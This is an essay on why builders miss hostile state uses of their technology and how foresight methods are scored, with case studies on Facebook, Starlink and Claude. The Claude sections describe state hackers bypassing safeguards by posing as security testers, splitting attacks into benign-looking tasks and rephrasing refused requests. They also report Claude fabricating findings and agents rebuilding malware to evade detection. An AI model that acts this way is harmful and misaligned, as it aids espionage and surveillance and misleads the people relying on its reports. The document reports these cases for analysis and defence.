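# Why technology builders fail to anticipate hostile state uses, and how well foresight methods work

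## What are hostile state uses, and what are foresight methods supposed to do?

A hostile state use of a technology is one in which a government or its proxies use it to harm people or other states, against the builder's stated purpose. Before the 2016 US presidential election, for example, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Facebook, using the same pages, groups and advertising tools that the company offered to shops and clubs. Hostile state use is a form of repurposing, which means using a technology for a purpose its builder did not design it for, though most repurposing is harmless.

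Foresight methods are structured procedures for thinking about possible futures. Companies, governments and researchers use them to try to notice dangers early enough to change a design or a plan. Whether the methods work depends on what they are meant to achieve, and their advocates promise different things.

### What makes a use hostile

Western security officials speak of "state threats", a term close in meaning to hostile state use but not identical. In *Old Wine, New Bottles?*, Redhead (2025) drew on 50 interviews with officials, researchers, journalists and practitioners, and found existing definitions ambiguous about intent and about how far the state itself must be responsible. His working definition has four criteria. The act must fall short of war or subvert the peacetime rules between states. A state must start or encourage it, whoever carries it out. It must be covert, deceptive,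 corrupt or coercive. And it must do intentional, politically motivated damage to another state.

That last criterion leaves out a government that turns a commercial tool on its own citizens at home, which still counts as a hostile state use because it harms people. EUR-Lex's summary *Dual-use export controls* says that EU rules require exporters to get authorisation for cyber-surveillance items that are likely to be used for internal repression.

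Hostile use differs from accident in intent. A ministry that exposes citizens' records by misconfiguring a cloud account does harm without meaning to. Redhead treats state negligence as a vulnerability that someone may later exploit, and would not call it a threat without evidence of malign intent.

Hostile state use is harder to separate from crime, because states hire criminals and criminals sell to states. British law separates them by who stands to benefit. The UK government's *State link* factsheet explains that the National Security Act 2023 covers acts that a person carries out for a foreign power or intends to benefit one, even if the main motive is money. It cites Daniel Houghton, a former government employee who tried in 2010 to sell secret files for £900,000 to people he took for Dutch intelligence officers. He did not face prosecution under the older law, which required an act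 useful to an "enemy", because the Netherlands was an ally and its officers had tipped off the British. Technology companies have even more trouble telling the two apart, because in their logs a gang that writes fraudulent emails with a chatbot for profit may look exactly like one that does so for a ministry.

States also use commercial technology in ordinary, lawful ways. Tax offices rent cloud storage, for example, and police search phones under warrant. *Countering state threats*, from Britain's Counter Terrorism Policing, places state threats beyond "typical statecraft". The phrase is reasonable but gives little help in deciding which uses are hostile. Legality isn't a sufficient test either, because a government can legalize its own repression.

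Whether a use counts as hostile therefore depends largely on who is judging it. Büscher and Kusche, in *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism* (2025), argue that intention is always something observers attribute to an actor. The US Congress wrote its own attributions into the U.S. Code, whose *Foreign Malign Influence Center* section defines foreign malign influence as a "hostile effort" by or for a "covered foreign country", names Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and lets an official add others. An identical campaign by an unlisted ally falls outside the definition until the official adds that ally. Britain, by contrast, replaced "enemy" with "foreign power" because it considered the activity more important than the country behind it. Even so, Defence Online (2026) reported in July that a new British law lets the Home Secretary designate foreign state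 bodies and state-linked groups, so a minister of the targeted state still decides. Tying the definition to harm and to the builder's stated purpose reduces this dependence on the observer but does not remove it, because somebody has to judge what counts as harm.

### Dual use and affordance

A technology is usually called dual use if it can serve both legitimate ends and harmful or military ones. *Creative Uses of IT* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2026) traces the two parts of this definition to different fields. The contrast between civil and military use came from nuclear research. The life sciences, where terrorists and accidents were the main worry, added the contrast between beneficial and harmful use.

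Computing doesn't fit well into either. The philosopher John Forge, whose definition Riebe and colleagues quote, calls an item dual use if weapons are not its main purpose but there is a high enough risk that people will use it to make a weapon, or a great enough threat that they will improvise one from it. By that definition, a social network that a government uses to track exiles is not dual use, because nobody has built a weapon. Other scholars doubt that information technology belongs in the category, because it is general-purpose and does not itself cause direct harm.

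Büscher and Kusche also object that calling a technology "dual use" suggests its developers and regulators can recognise the harmful use. That assumption holds for enriched uranium but is much weaker for a messaging service, or for software that other people will combine with other software. Büscher and Kusche prefer to think in terms of affordances.

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance". His *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". They depend on the animal as well as the object. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a small child. One object also has many affordances, so the same stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer.

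Gibson held that an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it. A postbox affords posting letters even to a person with no letter to post. Büscher and Kusche, like many later writers, emphasize perception. They use "affordance" to mean a possible use that a particular user perceives in a technology, given that user's aims and situation. If Gibson is right, a product's harmful uses are already possible on the day it is released. The builder is also badly placed to spot them if perception depends on aims, because the builder does not share the hostile user's aims.

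In Büscher and Kusche's survey of experts on extremism and technology, for example, one respondent suggested that extremists would use software for analysing court cases to learn which words and acts keep them out of prison. The researchers had not thought of this use. The same respondent expected the use of digital avatars to depend on the group, because Islamist groups would avoid them out of respect for their senior ideologues, while right-wing extremists might well adopt them.

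The concept of affordance thus leaves more room for uses nobody has yet imagined, but it is harder to apply than the concept of dual use. Officials can list dual-use goods, as the EU does with lasers, computers and nuclear materials, and require a licence for each. Nobody can list all the affordances of a general-purpose technology, so a team looking for them has no obvious point at which to stop.

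### Foresight and forecasting

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, distinguishes foresight from forecasting. Its *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019) describes forecasting as trying to predict a single correct future, and foresight as exploring several plausible futures to inform decisions. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* (2025) therefore offers its 25 disruptions, which are "not predictions", for challenging assumptions and testing strategies.

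A forecast is a dated statement about the future, often with a probability attached. It differs from other statements about the future in that people can later score it against what happened. Forecasters rarely commit to one future. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance, for example, allows that it may or may not happen.

A better argument for keeping the two apart is that probabilities make sense only over a closed list of possibilities, as Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) point out in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. No such list exists where new possibilities keep emerging, which is the situation the idea of affordance describes. Giving percentages then hides the fact that the list is incomplete. But a method that makes no predictions still needs a test it could fail. Derbyshire and colleagues, who are sympathetic to scenario planning, cite a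 count of 23 approaches to building scenarios and add that researchers have tested few of them for effectiveness.

The main methods are these:

- In a **pre-mortem**, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why.
- **Scenario planning** means building several contrasting stories of the future and testing plans against each.
- Practitioners of **constructive technology assessment (CTA)** work with developers and affected groups during development in order to change the design, though technology assessment as a field has paid little attention to malicious users.
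- In a **simulated interaction**, people act out the parties to a conflict, and the organisers take the decision they reach as the forecast.
- Forecasters who use **structured analogies** list similar past cases, rate how similar each one is and read off the outcomes.
- **Threat modelling** is the systematic listing of who might attack or misuse a system, how, and with what result.
- In **scored forecasting**, people put probabilities on dated questions and someone later marks them against events.

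### Four tests

One can ask four separate things of any of these methods.

*Does it yield more ideas?* The evidence is a count of ideas, ideally compared with the count from a group that spent the same time without the method. A longer list may still be worse if the added ideas are far-fetched or repeat each other.

One test of a foresight method is whether it corrects a team's confidence. If a team goes from 90% to 70% sure that its product is safe after an exercise, the exercise has corrected its confidence only if about 70% of products of that kind turn out to be safe. Studies that measure confidence before and after an exercise, but not outcomes, cannot show whether confidence was corrected or merely reduced.

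*Does it predict correctly?* This needs statements clear enough to mark, and it needs patience.

One test of a foresight exercise is whether it changes a decision. Under the OECD's definition, foresight should do this. Derbyshire and colleagues describe scenario planning as helping to change how strategists picture the world around them, which is a step towards changing their decisions. But an exercise can pass this test without improving the decision, for example if it frightens a company out of releasing a harmless product.

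A foresight method that succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the others. A workshop may identify sixty possible misuses without changing any probability estimate or plan, and an accurate forecast may go unread.

### Scoring a prediction

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that proved correct. It is informative only when compared with chance. If role-players choose among four possible endings to a conflict, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a hit rate of 40% is a modest improvement. If there are only two possible endings, 40% is worse than guessing. Hit rates can also mislead when events are rare. If only one product in twenty is put to serious hostile use by a state in a given year, a forecaster who always says "no" is right 95% of the time but never identifies the products that will be misused.

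Recall is the share of real threats that an exercise found. If ten hostile uses occur and the team had listed eight of them, recall is 80%. A forecaster who always says "no" scores zero. But a team can raise its recall by listing everything, and a list of 200 entries that includes eight real threats gives an engineer little idea where to start. The total is also uncertain, because states hide what they do. If there were actually fifteen hostile uses and the team missed the other five, true recall is about 53%.

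Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. In an illustrative set of 64 forecasts by Stephan Kolassa, nine of the twelve events given a 75% probability happened, which is perfect calibration at that level, but so did two of the eight events given a probability of zero. A good forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the standard ways of separating calibration from discrimination suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Questions about state misuse are seldom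 that uniform, so these methods may suit them less well.

The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts. For yes-or-no questions it is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of questions, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

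The score also removes the incentive to misstate one's beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on f, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made the point less formally, writing that forecasters who state only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fool only themselves.

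Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, each consider three events that might happen at a software company over the coming year. The first two happen and the third does not.

| Event within the year | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state runs propaganda accounts on the service | 1 | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| A state traces dissidents through its location data | 1 | 0.40 | 0.3600 | 0.05 | 0.9025 |
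| A state uses it to sabotage a power grid | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.163** | | **0.303** |

If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", Ana and Ben made the same three calls. Both have a hit rate of two in three and found one of the two real threats, a recall of 50%. Their Brier scores differ, however. Ben's forecasts were closer than Ana's on two of the three events, but he was nearly certain about the dissidents and wrong, which made his score worse than if he had answered 50% every time.

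Three questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If no state had traced dissidents, Ana would have scored 0.097 and Ben 0.0025, and that one change would have reversed their ranking.

Published scores are also not always on the same scale. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", so it runs from 0 to 2. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* (2021) shows that this exactly doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Ana's 0.163 would become 0.327 with no change in her skill.

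The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. In a football example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), one forecaster gives the eventual result, a Brazilian win, a 50% chance and splits the rest between a draw and a loss. Another gives it 55% and puts all the rest on a draw. The first gets a slightly better Brier score, but the second gets a better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result. The logarithmic penalty is infinite if a forecaster gave that result a 0% chance, whereas the Brier penalty is capped.

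## What have states done with other people's platforms, and who saw it coming?

Measuring the recall of any foresight method requires a record of the hostile uses that happened and of who expected them. Officials, journalists and the companies provide that record for Facebook and the satellite network Starlink. For AI models, it comes mostly from one American developer, Anthropic, which publishes reports on the misuse it finds.

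The cases fall into four classes: nobody foresaw the use; outsiders foresaw it, but the builder did not heed them; people inside the company foresaw it and accepted the risk; or the builder foresaw it and acted. A warning counts here only if it came before the event and described something close to what happened.

### The Internet Research Agency on Facebook

Facebook built its service for friends, clubs and businesses, and in Ukraine it looked like a tool for democracy. *Russian Disinformation on Facebook Targeted Ukraine Well Before the 2016 U.S. Election* (Priest, Jacoby and Bourg, 2018) describes how protesters used it during the 2014 revolution to organise medical deliveries and share ways of resisting the police.

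The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg was targeting Americans well before the 2016 election. *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019) describes the agency as "Kremlin-backed". In 2014, false stories spread online about a fire at a chemical company in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. The reporter Adrian Chen concluded that they were probably the agency's work, and discussed them in Alabama Public Radio's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015). "Blacktivist", one of the agency's false identities, later drew 11.2 million engagements from Facebook users, according to WABE's *Senate Report*. After the election, the agency's activity rose by 59% on Facebook and 238% on Instagram.

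Ukrainians complained early. Global Voices (2014) reported in August that Facebook was blocking the pages of pro-Ukrainian activists, who blamed mass complaints filed by "organized pro-Putin groups of Russian users". In May 2015 President Petro Poroshenko asked, in a question sent to a meeting at Facebook's headquarters, whether the company would open an office in Ukraine. The employees in the room laughed, and Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook might consider it. In June 2015 a Ukrainian official, Dmytro Shymkiv, met Facebook's regional head of policy in Kyiv. He says he told Facebook that "troll factories" were using fake accounts to promote false news. Chen's exposé of the agency had appeared in *The New York Times* earlier that month, on 2 June according to Nieman Lab, seventeen months before the election.

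Facebook disputes this. Its officials told Priest and colleagues that Shymkiv had talked about the rules for removing content and had not raised Russian misinformation. They also said that what they heard in Ukraine was not a preview of the American campaign.

A second warning came from Maria Ressa, the editor of the Philippine news site Rappler. In August 2016 she showed three Facebook employees how people close to President Rodrigo Duterte were using accounts on the platform to spread disinformation and call for violence against his critics. She says she told them the same could happen in the US election. Facebook removed the accounts only after she published her findings two months later.

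Facebook's security team had been watching for a different threat. Alex Stamos, who had recently left as the company's chief security officer, said the team had shut down accounts belonging to the GRU, Russian military intelligence, during the Ukraine crisis, but had not noticed the separate groups that ran phony accounts to spread false stories. Washington Examiner's *Senate report criticizes Obama FBI response to Russian interference* describes the Senate committee's finding that the Obama administration failed to warn Facebook and Twitter properly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that the companies cracked down on the known Russian accounts in mid-2017, months after the vote.

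### Myanmar's military on Facebook

In Myanmar, Facebook became the main source of news for many people, although the company had no staff there. The army ran pages that passed for independent news and opinion but spread its messages. From August 2017, soldiers drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh.

The best-documented early warning came from David Madden, an Australian entrepreneur living in Myanmar. In 2015 he gave employees at Facebook's headquarters a seminar on how Buddhist leaders were using the platform to call for killing and expelling the Rohingya. Facebook removed the posts he complained about, but admitted in 2018 that until recently it had not looked for coordinated abuse or networks of bad actors. That March, United Nations investigators said Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide. In August the company removed the account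 of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and other military accounts and pages.

Madden was right about the danger to the Rohingya, but his seminar dealt with preachers who posted openly. Acting fully on his warning would have meant removing more hate speech, and that alone might not have exposed an army hiding behind ordinary-looking pages.

### Russian forces on Starlink

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connects users through a small terminal, including in places without cables or masts. Ukraine received its first terminals four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its army soon relied on them. SpaceX does not operate in Russia.

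Russian troops used Starlink anyway, and according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026), they were obtaining terminals smuggled through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf as early as 2023. Units streamed drone footage to their command posts, usually over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and commanders watched it while directing individual soldiers by radio or Telegram. In autumn 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon began fitting Starlink antennas to cheap fixed-wing drones. Ukrainian jamming could not easily break the live link, so operators could hunt moving targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind the front.

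SpaceX had known for years that Starlink could steer weapons, because Ukraine was using it that way. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company was restricting use of the network for controlling attack drones (Kuragina, 2026, *Tethered to Starlink*). Warnings about Russian use followed a year later. On 11 February 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence released intercepted conversations of Russian soldiers about Starlink terminals, and Musk replied that, to the best of SpaceX's knowledge, it had sold none to Russia "directly or indirectly". In March two members of Congress, Raskin and Garcia (2024), wrote to Shotwell asking how many reports of illegal use the company had received and what it did with them.

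By April 2024 a whitelist was under discussion, which would allow only approved terminals to work. *Pentagon can't force Starlink to block service to Russians, US official says* (Defense One, 2024) reports that John Plumb, a Pentagon official, said the department could not make SpaceX adopt one. He called attempts by hostile buyers to get Starlink something "we just have to bake in". Although Plumb said in May that the United States, Ukraine and SpaceX had "successfully countered" Russian use for the time being (Pavliuk and Oliynyk, *Pentagon blocks access to Starlink for Russians in Ukraine*, 2024), the success did not last.

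Ukraine itself was wary of cutting off Starlink near the front. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, said that doing so would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations. Many Ukrainian terminals had been bought privately or donated by volunteers, and could not have been told apart from smuggled ones using any official list. According to Meduza, this is probably why neither Kyiv nor SpaceX acted decisively for two years.

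Drones prompted Ukraine to act against Russia's use of Starlink. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that one circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January 2026. The Insider names a strike on a passenger train as the formal trigger for Ukraine's response. By 31 January terminals in Ukraine lost their connection above 90 kilometres an hour, which is slower than most attack drones fly, and on 2 February Fedorov announced the whitelist. Within days Russian units reported mass disruption. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry said they had "lost all control". This is a partisan judgement, and bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* reports it as a Ukrainian claim.

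The designers of the whitelist expected cheating, so anyone with several terminals had to register them in person. This was meant to stop collaborators from registering terminals remotely for the Russian army, but Russia recruited people to go in person. *Ukraine's SBU Unveils Agents Who Illegally Activated 76 Starlink Terminals* (Savić, July 2026) reported that Russia had found unemployed Kyiv residents through Telegram and asked them to help its security service, the FSB, gain access to terminals. Khimich describes another agent who registered more than 1,000 terminals. He thinks the problem has no technical solution because a network that any civilian can join cannot reliably keep out an army, so somebody must either restrict civilian sales or accept the abuse.

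In October 2026 speed limits hit Ukraine's own drones, which were using Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. The drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour on 14 October, and above 60 to 80 the next day. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) presents the restrictions as leverage by the Trump administration in a dispute with President Volodymyr Zelensky, citing sources in the Western press. On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71% below the previous month's average, according to figures that Kuragina cites. The limits ended on 24 October, but by 12 November Zelensky was announcing their return. This is doubtful as a case of hostile state use, since Starshield exists to serve the US government. But Ukraine's dependence on the network gave Washington a means of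 pressure that nobody had to build for the purpose.

### The espionage campaign through Claude Code

Anthropic sells Claude Code as a tool for programmers that lets its AI model, Claude, write and run software and use other programs with little supervision. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using the tool to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions.

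The operators, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, got past Claude's training in two ways. They posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests, and their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes in a few minutes after hours of automated work. Claude also made up findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

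Anthropic itself had given the closest warning. In August 2025 it described criminals who used Claude to break into networks, though people directed each stage. It had expected such abilities to grow, but wrote that the speed at which they had done so at scale stood out. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It defended selling such a capable tool by arguing that defenders need the same abilities.

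### The cases of 2026

By the following September, Anthropic had many more cases to report. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One of them, GTG-20006, was Russian. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, explains that its activity matched Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections to their own servers, where they tried to infect phones and laptops. They also stole the software development kit for a military drone's vision system and used Claude to work out how the system was built. Defenders usually slow intruders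 by learning to recognise their malware, but this group had AI agents watch for detection and rebuild the malware until security products no longer flagged it.

Anthropic had again predicted something similar, warning in November 2025 that the methods of GTG-1002 would spread. Ten months later, it found every class of attacker it investigated using them. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warned in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking within months, but by then the period Anthropic's investigations covered was more than half over.

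Several Chinese offices used Claude for clerical work to support repression. One operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Falun Gong practitioners, with a heading in each file for leverage over the person. A single office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts. A local state security bureau had Claude draft daily briefings on dissidents abroad, asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote an internal manual for colleagues to do the same. A third operation, probably run by a contractor, scored between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity.

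Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It once refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions and Anthropic did not intervene.

The largest system was in Mali. Anthropic believes that one consultant in Bamako, working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do the engineering for a platform called Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by an AI model. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part of the platform that writes the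 dossiers. The platform can also recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings.

Claude wrote the software, but other models produced the dossiers on the government's own computers. When Anthropic banned the consultant, Mali therefore lost engineering help but kept the platform running. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that other actors had also moved to open-source models, which anyone can download, once the company's safeguards became too much trouble.

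In every surveillance case, the users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which rank below its most powerful models, the Fable and Mythos class. Mid-range models could do most of the sorting and summarising of text, so a safeguard that applied only to the most capable models would have missed every case. Klein said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

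### Sorting the cases

Any company that knows about a misuse and sells its product anyway accepts some of the risk. In the classification below, a builder counts as having acted only if it put a specific obstacle in the way of the misuse before it happened.

| Case | Earliest relevant warning | Main response | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency on Facebook | June 2015, from Chen and, by his account, Shymkiv | Mid-2017 | Foreseen by outsiders but unheeded |
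| Myanmar's military on Facebook | 2015, from Madden | August 2018 | Foreseen by outsiders but unheeded; the covert pages perhaps unforeseen |
| Russian use of Starlink | February 2023 for drones, February 2024 for smuggled terminals | February 2026 | Foreseen inside and accepted |
| Evasion of the Starlink whitelist | February 2026, in the registration rules | Arrests in July 2026 | Foreseen and acted on |
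| GTG-1002 on Claude Code | August 2025, from Anthropic | September 2025 | Foreseen and acted on |
| GTG-20006 on Claude | November 2025, from Anthropic | By August 2026 | Foreseen and acted on |
| Chinese surveillance offices on Claude | Anthropic's ban on such uses | By July 2026 | Foreseen and acted on, unevenly |
| Lakana 360 in Mali | Anthropic's ban on such uses | By July 2026, after deployment | Foreseen in kind; perhaps unforeseen in form |

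Some of these placements are debatable. Starlink belongs among the accepted risks because SpaceX, Kyiv and the Pentagon all knew of the smuggled terminals by early 2024 and left them working for most of the next two years. In SpaceX's defence, its largest group of users in the war zone feared the remedy more than the abuse. The company also did not ignore the problem entirely, if Plumb's May 2024 statement was accurate.

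The Mali case is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance without consent, so the company had thought of this kind of use. But a consultant who asks for help with a telephone database sounds like any other telecoms engineer. Anthropic noticed the same weakness in an Iranian case, where Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped write the surveillance software.

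A fourth-class case can still end badly. GTG-1002 got into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it, and an agent registered more than 1,000 terminals in a system whose designers had anticipated that tactic. An accurate prediction may be of little use if the countermeasure is weak. The clearest early success came in June 2026, when Anthropic banned the account behind a surveillance platform for the Persian Gulf while the project was still a pilot. The platform was apparently the work of a commercial vendor called S2T. Journalists had described a similar S2T product in 2023, but Anthropic presents its findings as independent, so the journalists' warning may have played no part.

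### Hindsight bias

The "unforeseen" class is almost empty, and one reason may be hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told some of them how it had ended, and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had been told, even when Fischhoff had made it up.

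Witnesses to a disaster, like Fischhoff's informed readers, already know the outcome. Shymkiv later wrote, in *Close encounters with Facebook falsehoods*, that Ukraine had warned Facebook a year ahead about the likelihood of Russian fake news in the US election. The Week's *Ukraine warned Facebook about Russia's misinformation campaigns back in 2015* quotes him as saying that Facebook replied, "We are an open platform". He may well be right, but he gave these accounts after Russian fake news in the US election had become famous.

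Records from the time are safer evidence, but they support a narrower claim. In 2014 Global Voices reported complaints that Russian users were getting Ukrainian accounts blocked. In May 2015 the most popular question to Zuckerberg, with 45,000 likes, was still about false abuse reports, and Global Voices (2015) treated his answer as an issue of content moderation and free expression. Facebook therefore had good reason to suspect organised Russian manipulation of its service, but the public complaints gave no sign that Russians would pose as American activists. Chen's article is the strongest reason to call the case foreseeable, because it showed the agency targeting Americans.

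Even a perfectly recorded warning that came true proves less than it seems to, because it has to be weighed against all the warnings that didn't. Suppose, hypothetically, that a platform receives 1,000 warnings of state misuse in a year, that ten serious misuses follow, and that a different warning had described each one. An investigator would later find a neglected warning for every misuse, a recall of 100%. But a manager who picked one of the 1,000 warnings at random beforehand would have had only a 1% chance of picking a correct one.

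That does not necessarily excuse the manager. If checking a warning takes one analyst two weeks, checking all 1,000 takes 2,000 weeks, or about 40 people working for a year. In 2018 Facebook was doubling the staff who removed hateful speech and fake accounts to 20,000. A company with that many staff can afford to investigate many false alarms for each real one, provided that the investigations themselves do little harm. Banning every accused account on suspicion would harm innocent users. The Ukrainian activists who lost their pages in 2014 believed this had happened to them.

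Fedorov's prediction about Starlink is a counterexample because he was warning against acting. He was probably right that a blanket cut-off could have been catastrophic for Ukraine's drones. But his prediction had little bearing on a whitelist, the better remedy that officials were already discussing in April 2024. When the whitelist arrived two years after his prediction, the defence ministry's adviser said that Ukrainian units had trouble only where they had not registered their terminals in time.

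A warning can also be right about an operation and wrong about its effects. Anthropic found that most of the influence operations it caught in 2026 drew little or no authentic engagement before it stopped them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). On this evidence, someone who correctly predicted that states would use AI to produce propaganda would mostly have been wrong to predict that these campaigns would sway the public.

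Finally, the record contains only misuse that somebody found. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team, said that the public knows about the 2026 cases only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed them. Investigators tend to look for the kinds of abuse they already have in mind, so the uses nobody foresaw are probably the most likely to be missing from the record.

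## Why do builders miss or discount these uses?

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) summarises them as ignorance, faulty reasoning, preoccupation with immediate results, commitment to basic values, and predictions that fail because people react to them. Merton's list does not cover Russian troops' continued use of Starlink, because that did not surprise SpaceX.

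Builders may miss or discount these uses for at least six reasons. They may not know what a security service wants. They may have no occasion to ask during their normal work, and no reward for asking. Warnings may not persuade the people who make decisions. The effects may become clear only once the technology is hard to change. Opponents may adapt to whatever the builder prepares for. Or the builder may understand the risk and accept it for the sake of growth or competition. Several of these explanations can be true of the same company, but they lead to different predictions, and a method that addresses one may not help with another.

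### Builders do not know what a security service wants

Telephone companies keep call records for billing, but a security service can use them to see who knows whom. An engineer who has never worked for such a service may build the database without thinking of that use. If this kind of ignorance is the main reason builders miss hostile uses, people who have lived under a hostile state should see the danger before builders do, and builders should do better once someone gives them the missing information.

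Outsiders saw the danger first at Facebook. Ukrainians and the Philippine editor Maria Ressa had watched organised accounts operate in their own countries, while the company's security team was looking for military hackers. In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) argue that this is common because builders rarely talk to affected communities, who can easily see many of the harms that builders overlook. This is their judgement, and their white paper, written for a group of American computing researchers, does not count cases.

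There is some experimental evidence that information helps. For *Blip*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built a website that automatically collects and summarises reports of technology's harms from outlets such as WIRED and The Verge. Nine computer scientists first listed harms in a field such as social media from memory and web searches. They then used the site's catalogue of about 5,700 summaries and added an average of seven more harms each. In a second study, each of six researchers found several harms relevant to their own projects, in under 15 minutes on average.

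Both samples are very small, and a longer list is not necessarily more accurate. The catalogue also contains only reported harms, so it can help a builder recognise a repeat of a known abuse but not a new kind.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when a technology's ordinary purpose is close to surveillance. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues studied three decades of research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 later patents that cited them, and read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. About 90% of these described technology for extracting data about people, and 68% targeted bodies or body parts. Surveillance patents cited half of the 1990s papers that had any patent citations, and 79% of those from the 2010s.

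Kalluri and colleagues conclude that the researchers fully anticipated these uses, since they described them in their own words. That is fair for a paper that proposes "people monitoring in public areas". But the 90% also includes software that labels the objects in a photograph of an office, and the computer search counted a patent as surveillance if it contained certain words. A surveillance patent may also come from other people, years after the paper it cites. The study therefore shows that much of the field knew it was building tools for watching people, but not that the researchers foresaw which governments would use them or against whom.

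The papers' language may have made the question easier to avoid. Nature Asia (2025), summarising a later version of the study, mentions papers that refer to people as "objects".

### Nobody asks them to look, or rewards them for it

Builders who know enough to foresee a misuse may still never think about it. If their work routines and incentives are the cause, we would expect them to agree that misuse matters but ignore it unless someone requires them to address it, and then do the minimum.

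Do and colleagues found much the same when they interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. All had worked in or with industry, and nine had released a product to the public. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered whether and how the researchers considered the unintended consequences of their work.

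All 20 called the question important, but they thought about consequences only when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. None had used existing brainstorming tools, such as the Tarot Cards of Tech.

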